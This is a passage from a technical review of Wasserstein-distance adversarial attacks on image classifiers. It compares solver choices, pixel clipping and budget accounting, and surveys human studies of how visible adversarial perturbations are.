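For example, suppose a row has a stretch of pixels at 0.8 followed by a stretch at 0.2, and every pixel sends 5% of its mass to each neighbour. A pixel inside the bright stretch sends out 0.08 and receives 0.04 from each side, so it stays at 0.8. The last bright pixel sends out 0.08 but receives 0.04 from one side and only 0.01 from the other, so it falls to 0.77. The first dark pixel sends out 0.02 and receives 0.05, so it rises to 0.23. These two pixels change by about eight of the 256 intensity levels, and the rest stay the same.

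An amplified picture of the perturbation would show this as a dark line beside a bright one, tracing the object's outline. In the altered image, the edge looks slightly softer.

As γ grows, gⱼ/γ goes to zero and the gradient drops out of the softmin rule. Distance still matters, because λ, the weight on distance, grows with γ to keep the plan within the budget. Each pixel then spreads its mass according to distance alone, which is an ordinary blur. The blur is the same whichever classifier is attacked, and subtracting the original from the blurred image leaves the edges.

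Wong and colleagues varied 1/γ from 1 to 1,000 and found that strong smoothing (low 1/γ) blurred the images and raised the budget needed to fool the classifier. When 1/γ was 1 or 10, the blurring was so severe that the attack found no adversarial images, and at 100 it almost always failed for the same reason.

They also raised the distance in the cost matrix to higher powers, up to the fifth. The fifth power leaves the cost of moving one pixel at 1 but raises the cost of moving two pixels from 2 to 32. They describe the resulting images as more "blocky", with more pixels moved in larger amounts, which partly counteracted the blur. However, they write in the caption to the same images that changing the power made no significant difference, so the effect was probably slight.

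Wu and colleagues are probably right about the outlines, although on handwritten digits the black background keeps changes near the strokes regardless of the smoothing. An exact attack could also follow an edge if the classifier's gradient were large there.

### Large steps and blurry perturbations

The size of the gradient step also affects how the perturbation looks. To show the effect of smoothing in projected Sinkhorn, Wu and colleagues used a small step of 0.01 and 1,000 iterations. With a step of 0.1, as Wong and colleagues had used, the perturbations were often blurry and did not necessarily show clear shapes, but they were still much denser than those from exact projection or lightly smoothed Frank-Wolfe.

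This is probably because the step size changes the balance between the two terms in the projected Sinkhorn objective. The published smoothing for CIFAR-10, γ = 1/3000, is stronger than it looks because the solver first scales the image to a total mass of 1, which makes each pixel value tiny and its square much smaller still.

For a mid-grey colour image of 32×32 pixels, a gradient step of 0.1 and a budget of 0.005, using the whole budget in the directions given by the gradient would lower the squared-distance term by at most about 0.00000065. Spreading the same budget evenly over neighbouring pixels would lower the smoothing term by about 0.000013, 20 times as much. The minimum is therefore close to a blur. A larger step moves w further from the original, which gives the squared-distance term more weight, so the gradient has more influence on the result.

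Wu and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, and add that the smoothing term grows with the number of pixels, so larger images need a smaller γ. They also found that small steps made projected Sinkhorn almost useless as an attack, because each projection pulled the image back towards the original. Steps of 0.1 or 1 made progress, but the loss fluctuated erratically, and a step of 1 often caused numerical overflow.

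### What smoothing costs in accuracy and strength

Wu and colleagues tested the projection separately from any classifier. They generated two random 400-pixel images, a and b, and scaled each to a total mass of 1. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.797. They then used each solver to project b onto the set of images within a given distance of a. With a limit of 0.5, the correct projection is exactly 0.5 from a, because the closest allowed image to one outside the limit is on the boundary. With a limit of 1, b is already allowed, so it should stay at 0.797.

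| Solver | Distance from a, limit 0.5 | Distance from a, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 0.001 | 0.267 | 0.356 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 0.0002 | 0.402 | 0.498 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 0.0001 | 0.437 | 0.555 |
| Exact dual projection | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| Correct answer | 0.500 | 0.797 |

The last column is the more surprising, because the solver moved the image a long way towards a even though no correction was needed. Reducing γ helped, but it raised the number of rounds from 28 to 205 in the test with a limit of 0.5, and the calculation failed at γ = 0.00005.

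The same loss appears in real attacks. On 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, images from projected Sinkhorn averaged only 0.11 from their originals. The averages were 0.44 for exact projection and 0.40 for Frank-Wolfe, after a correction to keep pixel values valid. Hu and colleagues also found that the original attack often used less than half its budget.

An attack is weaker when it leaves part of its budget unused. The next table gives adversarial accuracy, in percent, from the comparison by Wu and colleagues. For projected Sinkhorn, "stronger" and "weaker" smoothing mean γ = 1/1000 and 1/1500 on MNIST, 1/3000 and 1/10,000 on CIFAR-10, and 1/100,000 and 1/200,000 on ImageNet. The ImageNet results come from only 100 photographs, 72% of which the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

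| Data and budget | Sinkhorn, stronger smoothing | Sinkhorn, weaker smoothing | Exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1 | failed | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
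| ImageNet, 0.005 | 52.4 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Projected Sinkhorn could lower CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 65.6% at that budget, because halving γ again caused numerical failure. With the smoothing that Wong and colleagues used, accuracy was 85.7%. Frank-Wolfe is almost as strong as exact projection even though it also uses smoothing, so the problem is the amount of smoothing relative to the rest of the objective.

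The value of γ alone doesn't show how much of its budget an attack will use. On MNIST, with γ = 0.001 for both, projected Sinkhorn used about a fifth of its budget and Frank-Wolfe about four fifths. Frank-Wolfe scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, and 0.001 is small next to that. In projected Sinkhorn, γ is weighed against the squares of tiny pixel values, so the same setting has more effect.

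The difference between solvers also matters for defences. Wong and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on images from their own attack. At a budget of 0.5, it was 86.5% accurate against projected Sinkhorn with the original smoothing, but only 0.6% accurate against exact projection. Even at a budget of 0.1, exact projection cut its accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary classifier, so the training had made it much more vulnerable to the exact attack. Wu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the attack used in training. A classifier they trained with Frank-Wolfe instead kept at least 59.7% accuracy against all three attacks at a budget of 0.5.

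### Later solvers

Hu and colleagues' solver keeps the entropic smoothing but limits pixel values and changes the gradient step. The original step changes every pixel by the same amount, even where the gradient is close to zero. The new step is proportional to the gradient and much larger, changing a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass.

Hu and colleagues measured the two changes separately on the MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack. At a budget of about 0.26, the original attack left accuracy at 91%. Larger steps reduced it to 69%, and making them proportional to the gradient reduced it to 8%. A smoothed attack can therefore be strong if its steps are large enough and put most of the change where the gradient is largest. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of why large steps help. Hu and colleagues did not test how the smoothing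 affected the look of their images.

Wegel and colleagues removed the smoothing. Their attack takes a gradient step on the flows of mass between neighbouring pixels, then projects these flows so that their absolute values add up to at most ε and no pixel becomes negative. With both attacks limited to 30 iterations, theirs was about 160 times faster than the original, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger.

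One might expect the opposite from an attack that wastes no budget on smoothing. Thirty iterations may have been too few for it to find small perturbations, and Wegel and colleagues say they had not yet evaluated the attack thoroughly. They also show an image attacked by both methods, beside its original, but one example isn't enough to tell whether one method generally leaves more visible artefacts.

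### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Two attacks with the same nominal budget can leave different artefacts if their solver settings differ. In the three-pixel example, the classifier, gradient and budget were the same, and γ determined whether the mass went to one pixel or spread out. A study that compares Wasserstein images with those from another attack should therefore report the solver, its smoothing and its step size.

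An evaluation of perceptual quality should also report the Wasserstein distance between the original and finished images, which Wu and colleagues calculated exactly with a linear programming solver. Without this distance, readers can't tell whether a heavily smoothed attack looks mild only because it used little of its budget, as projected Sinkhorn did on MNIST.

Even if the distances were matched, we would still not know which artefact is worse. Exact projection makes larger changes to fewer pixels, while heavy smoothing makes smaller changes along many edges. None of the four groups asked people to compare the results.

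A stronger solver does not always produce better adversarial images. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, a thesis that extends the work on exact projection, Wu (2020) notes that some of its attacked images seem to have changed meaning, so they may not count as adversarial.

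## Brightness changes, out-of-range pixels and clipping

The Wasserstein distance a paper reports may not describe the image a viewer sees. Some definitions of the distance don't account for overall brightness. Some attacks also produce pixels brighter than white, which no screen can show, and clipping them to white changes the distance.

### Dimming an image at no cost

If the definition scales both images to a total mass of 1 before comparing them, differences in overall brightness don't affect the distance. A copy with every pixel at half brightness becomes identical to the original after scaling, so the distance between them is 0.

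Hu and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs no gradient or solver. They divided every pixel of the MNIST test digits by 30, which left each digit at distance 0 from its original. The classifier trained to resist the original Wasserstein attack mislabelled 86% of the dimmed digits, although it is 97.3% accurate on unaltered ones.

A white stroke divided by 30 has a brightness of 0.033, about eight steps above black on the 256-step scale. The digit is probably hard to read on an ordinary screen, and nobody would confuse it with the original, so an image at a distance of 0 from the original can still have very low fidelity.

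The original attack could not exploit this flaw, because it scaled its finished images back to the original total. The definition was at fault, and Hu and colleagues corrected it by adding two conditions. For an original x and a budget ε, the allowed images are now

B(x, ε) = {x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, Σᵢ x′ᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i}

The second condition fixes the total mass, which rules out dimming, and the third keeps every pixel between black and white. Wu and colleagues similarly avoid dimming by defining the distance only for images of equal total mass.

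As written, the corrected definition still allows an image's colour to change with zero distance. It divides each colour channel by its own total, but fixes only the total over all three channels. For example, a uniform grey image with values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can become a uniform tan one with (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). Each channel is still uniform, so the distance is 0, and the total is still 1.5 per pixel. The attack moves mass only within channels, so it would not produce this tint, but the definition should fix each channel's total separately.

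The defence by Levine and Feizi guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same for every image within some Wasserstein distance of the original, provided the pixel values in each image sum to 1. The guarantee does not cover changes in overall brightness if the classifier receives raw pixels, though dimming has no effect if the system first scales each image to that total.

Fixing the total brightness also excludes some harmless changes. For example, dimming a picture by 1% changes each pixel by less than three of the 256 brightness levels, but the dimmed picture is outside the corrected set however large the budget is.

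### Pixels brighter than white

A transport plan cannot make a pixel darker than black, but it does not limit how much mass a pixel receives. With a 5×5 window, one pixel could collect the mass of 25 white ones.

Wu and colleagues left out the upper limit on pixel values while searching for an attack, then checked the results on 100 MNIST digits at ε = 0.5. In the table, "corrected" means they applied a final step to bring the pixels back into range. The distances are averages, and the other two columns show the worst value among the 100 digits.

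| Attack | Distance from original | Brightest pixel | Share of mass above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 0.110 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| Exact projection, uncorrected | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| Exact projection, corrected | 0.445 | 1.00 | under 0.0001% |
| Frank-Wolfe, uncorrected | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe, corrected | 0.399 | 1.00 | under 0.0001% |

A pixel with value 4.12 holds more brightness than four white pixels, but a screen shows it as ordinary white. An uncorrected attack can therefore hide brightness by moving it from one white pixel onto another. The viewer sees the dark gap left behind, but not the bright mark that normally goes with it. On a handwritten digit, this would look like holes in the strokes.

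The classifier, however, receives the full 4.12, a value far outside the range of its training images. Part of an uncorrected attack's success may therefore come from inputs that an ordinary image file cannot store.

### How clipping can break the budget

The usual remedy for out-of-range pixels is clipping, which sets values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Clipping cannot increase the pixel norm of a perturbation, because the original value is always in range and clipping can only bring a pixel closer to it. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.9 and the attack raises it to 1.2, clipping reduces the change from 0.3 to 0.1.

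Wasserstein distance has no such protection. Moving 0.3 from the first to the second of two adjacent white pixels, (1, 1), gives (0.7, 1.3). The distance, divided by the total mass of 2, is 0.15. Clipping the result to (0.7, 1) removes 0.3 units of mass. As Wu and colleagues point out, the distance from the original is then undefined, because the two images no longer have the same mass.

The distance is defined again once each image is scaled to a total of 1. The original becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the clipped image about (0.41, 0.59), which are 0.09 apart. Clipping has reduced the distance in this case.

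Adding a third white pixel, ten pixels beyond the second, reverses the result. Moving 0.3 from the first pixel to the second gives a distance of 0.3/3 = 0.1. Clipping changes the image to (0.7, 1, 1), which scales to about (0.26, 0.37, 0.37). The distant pixel then has 37% of the mass instead of 33%, and the extra share has to travel ten pixels. The distance rises to 0.44, more than four times what it was before clipping.

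In a full image, clipping removes mass from one place, and scaling then spreads the same share of mass over the whole frame. If clipping removes 0.1% of the mass from the centre of an evenly lit 32×32 image, that mass moves about 12 pixels on average. This alone produces a Wasserstein distance of about 0.012, more than twice a budget of 0.005.

Hu and colleagues found such errors when they combined their stronger attack with the original projection and clipping. The images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. At a nominal ε of 0.1, that would mean an average distance of 0.15 and sometimes more than 0.3. The original attack rarely had this problem because it left so much of its budget unused.

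Clipping does not change what the viewer sees, because a screen shows pixel values of 1.3 and 1 identically. But if a study compares the visible quality of two attacks at the same ε, and only one attack's images are clipped, the actual Wasserstein distances may differ by a factor of two or three.

### Keeping pixels in range

Both groups replaced clipping with methods that put a price on sending mass to a pixel that is already full.

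The constrained Sinkhorn method of Hu and colleagues scales each image to a total mass of 1 and caps each pixel at 1 divided by the original total. For a digit with a total mass of 100, the cap is 0.01, which becomes 1 when the attack scales the image back up. The solver keeps an extra multiplier for each pixel, which is zero while the pixel is below the cap and positive if the pixel would otherwise exceed it. The solver stops only when the transport cost is no more than 1% over budget and the total mass is within 1% of the correct value.

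On an ordinary MNIST classifier, the cap raised the attack's running time from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the previous step's multipliers cut this to 38 minutes. The average budget needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.443 to 0.460, so the cap weakened the original attack only slightly. Adding the stronger gradient steps then reduced the required budget to 0.135.

Wu and colleagues instead look for the closest transport plan that meets every limit at once: each pixel sends out exactly its original mass, no pixel receives more than 1, and the total cost stays within the budget. Their algorithm alternates between two adjustments:

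1. With the prices on full pixels held fixed, find the price on distance by bisection, as in dual projection.
2. With the price on distance held fixed, adjust the prices on full pixels in 10 or 20 small steps.

A few hundred rounds bring the pixels into range to about three decimal places. This correction is too slow to repeat after every gradient step, so they recommend applying it once, to the finished plan. The table gives adversarial accuracy, in percent, before and after the correction.

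| Data and budget | Exact projection, before | After | Frank-Wolfe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 48.3 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 16.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The largest increase is on MNIST, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the many white pixels in the digits. A white pixel can darken only if its mass ends up in a pixel that is not yet white, so an entirely white image cannot change. The correction should therefore also remove some artefacts, such as isolated dark holes in a white area, because any mass that leaves a white pixel now has to brighten another pixel visibly.

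Projected Sinkhorn had no comparable correction, so Wu and colleagues allowed its pixel values to exceed the upper limit. This gave the older attack an advantage in their comparison, but it still performed worse.

The corrected figures may still understate what a valid attack can do, because the attack searches without the upper limit and the correction may undo the changes that fooled the classifier. The clearest sign is in the results for the MNIST classifier trained on projected Sinkhorn images. Its accuracy against uncorrected Frank-Wolfe images fell from 0.8% at ε = 0.1 to 0% at ε = 0.5, but after correction it rose from 4.8% to 39.6% over the same range.

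A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as ε grows. Exact projection also cut the classifier's accuracy to 0.6% at the same budget, so the 39.6% must come from the method and not from the classifier.

The correction matters much less for some other classifiers. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against Frank-Wolfe, it raised accuracy under exact projection at ε = 0.005 from 56.2% to only 56.8%. Under Frank-Wolfe, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.9% to 62.6%.

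### Letting mass appear and disappear

Unbalanced transport drops the requirement that the two images have the same mass. Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, argues that it suits images better, because scaling every image to a total of 1 loses information. The formula is

minimise Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + η Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ + τ KL(p, x) + τ KL(q, z)

where p holds the row sums of the plan Π, q holds its column sums, and

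KL(a, b) = Σᵢ (aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) − aᵢ + bᵢ)

The first two terms are the ordinary transport cost and entropic smoothing. The row sums may now differ from the original image x, and the column sums from the altered image z, with τ setting the penalty for these differences. Mass has been removed where a row sum is below x, and added where a column sum is below z.

For example, suppose a white pixel and the black pixel beside it swap places, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Ordinary transport moves all the mass, at a cost of 1. Without the smoothing term, the best unbalanced plan moves a share s = exp(−1/(2τ)) and destroys and recreates the rest, at a total cost of 2τ(1 − s).

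| τ | Share of mass that moves | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | almost none | 0.02 |

Subramanyam sets τ to 0.01 and describes a cost matrix where a move to the next pixel costs 1. With these values, the formula counts the swap as one white pixel disappearing and another appearing. The cost would still be 0.02 if the two pixels were at opposite corners of the image, so the formula loses the sensitivity to distance that was the reason for using transport.

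Dimming again adds little to the distance. Dividing an image by 30 adds about 0.0067 per unit of mass, less than ordinary transport adds for moving 1% of the mass by one pixel. The attack's limit of 0.2 applies only to movement in the transport plan, so it does not count mass that appears or disappears. The attack cut an ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy to 1.7% and a CIFAR-10 classifier's to 0%. Subramanyam notes that the attack's distance is not comparable with those in earlier attacks, so these results cannot show whether it is stronger than those attacks at equal distance.

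The visual evidence is a set of example images that Subramanyam inspected, with no panel of viewers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images, the changes look like localised patches, and the largest are in the bright foreground. Subramanyam attributes the patches to mass moving short distances. That explanation is doubtful at τ = 0.01, where the formula strongly discourages moving mass.

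Raising the smoothing η to 0.01 distorted the picture severely. Lowering γ, which controls how closely the result follows the gradient step, from 0.5 to 0.005 blurred and dimmed the picture. Changing τ from 0.01 to 1 made little visible difference, although in the swap example the same change increases the moved share of the mass from almost none to 61%. The look of these images may therefore depend more on the gradient step than on the transport.

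Subramanyam also compared magnified images from three attacks. The attack by Hu and colleagues left more artefacts, the original Wasserstein attack reduced the brightness, and the unbalanced attack looked closest to the unaltered picture. Blurring, which lowers the peak brightness of thin strokes, is a likelier cause of the lost brightness than clipping. Clipping could explain some of the loss, but projected Sinkhorn put at most 3.6% of the mass above white in the check on MNIST digits at ε = 0.5. The comparison is weak evidence that unbalanced transport improves fidelity, because the attacks had no common budget and Subramanyam, who designed the unbalanced attack, was the only judge.

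## How people detect adversarial changes

Subramanyam compared three Wasserstein attacks by eye, with no other observers. Other researchers have shown altered images to dozens or hundreds of people, but they used other kinds of attack, so their results apply to Wasserstein images only by inference. How far the results apply depends on what the researchers asked people to do.

### What each task measures

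In an adjustment task, the participant strengthens a change along one direction, step by step, until it becomes visible. The smallest change they report seeing is the just-noticeable difference for that direction. No answer is right or wrong, so a person who waits to be sure gets a higher threshold than someone with the same eyesight who responds sooner.

A forced-choice test mostly removes the effect of participants' caution about calling an image altered. Participants see two images, know that exactly one is altered, and have to choose which. Those who see no difference score about 50%, however cautious they are.

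Labelling single images as altered or clean most closely resembles the work of an inspector who has no original for comparison. Performance is measured by the share of altered images that people flag (hits) and the share of clean images that they flag (false alarms). Both rates are needed, because someone who flags every image catches every attack but also flags every clean image.

Some researchers show people an original image and its altered copy and ask whether the two are the same. This measures fidelity, and pairs of identical images give the false-alarm rate. Other researchers ask which of two images looks more realistic, which measures naturalness if the images show different scenes.

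### How to read a forced-choice score

Suppose participants pick the altered image in 150 of 250 trials. The score is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 250), or about 3.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 54% to 66%. This excludes the 50% expected from guessing, so participants can see the alteration at least some of the time.

A score of 60% can mean that people saw the change in only one trial out of five. If they answer correctly whenever they see it and otherwise guess between two options, the share k of trials in which they see it satisfies 0.6 = k + (1 − k)/2, so k is 20%.

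The interval assumes that the trials are independent. If 25 people each did ten trials, some would spot the changes more reliably than others, so answers from the same person would tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the interval widens to about 52% to 68%. Many small user studies would be unable to distinguish a score of 60% from guessing.

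### Adjusting a photograph until the change shows

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used an adjustment task to test several distance measures at once. If a measure matches human perception, all just-noticeable versions of a photograph should be equally far from the original by that measure, whatever kind of change produced them.

The experiment used 299×299-pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each changed along ten directions. Eight directions moved a chosen set of colour values towards the middle of the 256-step scale, all by the same number of steps. The sets ranged from a single red value to all 268,203 values in the photograph. The other two directions came from ordinary gradient attacks on the Inception V3 classifier.

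Participants pressed one arrow key to strengthen the change and another to weaken it, and submitted the image when they first saw a difference. They could go back to the original at any time. In the eight simple directions, the change stopped at 128 steps. Participants who still saw no difference at that point could give up.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which the picture stayed the same for 19 key presses and became very noisy at the twentieth. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped between the 18th and 22nd press in all four checks.

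Four of the panda results show how badly the usual norms fit what people notice. The middle column gives the median number of steps at which people noticed the change, and this number is also the ℓ∞ norm of the change. The last three columns are calculated from the medians. The 3-norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed differences.

| What changed | Values changed | Steps when noticed | 1-norm | 2-norm | 3-norm |
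|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only, 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| All channels, 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| All channels, central 101×101 square | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| The whole photograph | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |

A norm that matched perception would have the same value in every row. The 1-norm varies by a factor of 285, the 2-norm and the ℓ∞ norm by more than nine, and the 3-norm by about three.

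A further comparison rules out every pixel norm as a measure of visibility. When two directions change the same number of values, s, by the same number of steps, a, the p-norm is a × s^(1/p) for both, so people should notice both changes at the same step if any p-norm determines visibility. In the cat photograph, however, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 steps and a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. A statistical test comparing the full spread of answers gave a probability of about one in 100,000 for a difference this large by chance.

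Sen and colleagues tested two other measures, which also failed. One was SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and the other was the distance between the activations in Inception V3's last hidden layer. In the macaw photograph, the median network distance at which people noticed the change was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for one of the gradient attacks. This gap is unsurprising because the attack was built to disturb this network.

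To find which measure came closest, they also divided the distance of every just-noticeable image by the distance between the photograph and a black image, then calculated the standard deviation of the results for each measure. The pixel 3-norm had the lowest standard deviation.

This score's weakness is that it rewards any measure that puts visible changes very close to the original relative to black. Squaring a distance whose scaled values are all small would lower the score without changing how the measure ranks any two images. But the ratios in the panda table do not depend on this scaling, and they also favour the 3-norm over the three usual norms.

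Results for the cat photograph suggest why an intermediate norm fits. The threshold for noticing a change was 35 steps for an 8×12 rectangle and 12 steps for the 101×101 square. The square has 106 times as many values, but its threshold was lower only by a factor of 2.9. The ℓ∞ norm predicts no difference, the 2-norm predicts a factor of 10.3, and the 3-norm predicts 4.7. A change is easier to notice over a larger area, but the effect is much smaller than the 2-norm predicts.

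### A different earth mover's distance

Sen and colleagues also rejected the earth mover's distance, which is another name for Wasserstein distance. In the cat photograph, people noticed a change to the small rectangle at a far lower distance than a change to the whole picture. It would be easy to take this as a human test of the distance that Wasserstein attacks use, but the printed formula is for a different one:

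EMD(x₀, x) = inf ∫ |a − b| dγ(a, b)

Here a and b are single numbers on a line, and γ ranges over the ways of turning one image into the other when both are "treated as histograms". The attacks move mass across a plane, so each position needs two coordinates.

The formula does not specify what the line represents. If it is the brightness scale, the distance compares how many pixels have each brightness and ignores where they are. The row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and its reverse, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), are 0 apart by this measure, while the attacks' distance between them is 0.6, because 0.3 of the mass has to move two pixels. If the line is a list of pixels read row by row, moving mass to the pixel directly below counts as moving it 299 places in these photographs instead of one.

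The eight simple directions also change the total brightness, as any change to a single value does. The two-dimensional distance used by the attacks is undefined for such pairs unless the images are first scaled to equal mass, so the experiment doesn't directly test it. The case against that distance as a perceptual measure still depends on calculated examples, such as the black and white dots on flat grey.

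### Equal limits, unequal visibility

Sen and colleagues built on an experiment by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who showed people altered thumbnails from MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test whether they would still give the true label. People could name different things in two thumbnails that were equally far from the original in a pixel norm. Sen and colleagues point out that people can see a change in a normal-sized picture well before it alters what they would call the object.

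*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) measured how visible seven attacks were to people. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw two images for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then said whether the images were the same. One was a photograph from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the other was its altered copy. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

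Each altered image was made against a classifier trained to resist that attack, and each attack was run at three limits. The table gives the percentage of pairs that people called different.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2, 4 and 8 steps of 255) | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| ℓ2 | 8 | 12 | 51 |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| Warping | 8 | 17 | 37 |
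| Recolouring | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| LPIPS limit, projected gradient method | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| LPIPS limit, penalty method | 14 | 27 | 45 |

People called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the 7% they called different at the smallest ℓ∞ change is barely above the false alarm rate. Doubling the ℓ∞ limit from two steps to four raises the share called different by four percentage points, but doubling it again raises it by another 28.

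Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the answers with LPIPS, the distance computed from a neural network's activations. When that network was AlexNet, an attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at r = 0.94 with how often people noticed its changes. Sen and colleagues found much weaker agreement for their network distance, but they tested whether the distance was the same every time a person noticed a change, whereas the correlation compares averages over many images.

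Despite the high correlation, people noticed the last two attacks in the table at different rates under the same LPIPS limit. At the large limit, they noticed one in 25% of pairs and the other in 45%. The correlation also may not hold for the few strong specks that an exact Wasserstein attack can leave, because none of the seven attacks is designed to produce them.

Results are similar for recent attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four such attacks, each changing pixel values by at most 16 steps out of 255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. They were told that exactly half were altered and asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

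| Attack | Flagged as altered | Average 2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.057 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.060 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.044 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.036 |

All 40 images were altered, but everyone had to pick 20, so the four rates must average 50% however visible the changes were. The rates rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect each one. If the researchers had left out AnyAttack and asked people to pick half of the remaining 30 images, the average for the other three attacks would have risen from 39% to 50%, even though the images were the same.

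People picked AnyAttack images almost three times as often as M-Attack images, even though both attacks had the same ℓ∞ limit. The 2-norm doesn't explain the ranking either, because SSA-CWA images have the largest average change by that measure and people flagged them much less often than AnyAttack images.

### Labelling images without an original

Zhao and colleagues ran another study, which did measure detection. Participants labelled 50 images as perturbed or clean. M-Attack-V2 had altered half of the images, and the rest were untouched. The results are averages over ten groups of users.

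| Largest pixel change | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 42% | 2% |
| 8 steps | 27.4% | 6.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the images with the larger change pass a human check. This holds for their participants, but they were reluctant to call any image altered. When they flagged an image at 16 steps, they were right about 95% of the time.

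Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such answers, separates eyesight from caution. It assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of varying strength, and that the viewer flags every image above some cutoff. The distance between the average impressions from altered and clean images, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot tell the images apart.

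The rates for 16 steps give a d′ of about 1.85. A viewer with this sensitivity and a neutral cutoff would catch about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flag 18% of the clean ones. For 8 steps, d′ is about 0.88, and a viewer with a neutral cutoff would catch 67% and wrongly flag 33%. An inspector willing to accept false alarms could therefore catch most of the images that "passed".

At a limit of 8 steps, people detected adversarial changes more often when they could see the original image. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants, who saw the original, called 39% of ℓ∞ pairs different, with 4.1% false alarms. Without the original, participants flagged 27.4% of M-Attack-V2 images, with 6.9% false alarms. This difference is expected, but the attacks and participants also differed.

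### Large changes that people accept

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, tried to make adversarial changes look natural, without limiting their size. Their colour attack gives a greyscale copy of the photograph to a network that adds plausible colours, then adjusts the colour hints that guide this network until the classifier makes a mistake. To avoid implausible colours, such as blue roads, it takes hints from the original in regions where the network's colour predictions are most certain. Their texture attack blends in texture from a picture of another class.

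Mechanical Turk workers saw an altered and an unaltered image for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. For each attack, at least ten people judged each of 600 pairs. A preference score of 0.5 means workers chose the altered image half the time. The table gives the average largest change as a share of the full brightness range.

| Attack | Largest change | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
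| Ordinary gradient attack, small | 0.05 | about 0.50 |
| Ordinary gradient attack, medium | 0.21 | 0.355 |
| Ordinary gradient attack, large | 0.35 | 0.332 |
| Colour, hints from two regions | 0.49 | 0.437 |
| Colour, hints from four regions | 0.45 | 0.473 |
| Texture, lightest setting | 0.20 | 0.433 |
| Texture, heaviest setting | 0.32 | 0.406 |

The colour attack with hints from four regions changes some values by almost half the range, more than the large gradient attack, yet people chose its images nearly half the time. This is good evidence that the form of a change matters more than its peak size. It isn't evidence that the changes are invisible, although Bhattad and colleagues describe both attacks as imperceptible.

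With 6,000 independent judgements, the 95% interval around 0.473 would run from about 0.46 to 0.49, so people preferred the real images slightly but measurably. Judgements of the same image are not independent, so the true interval is wider.

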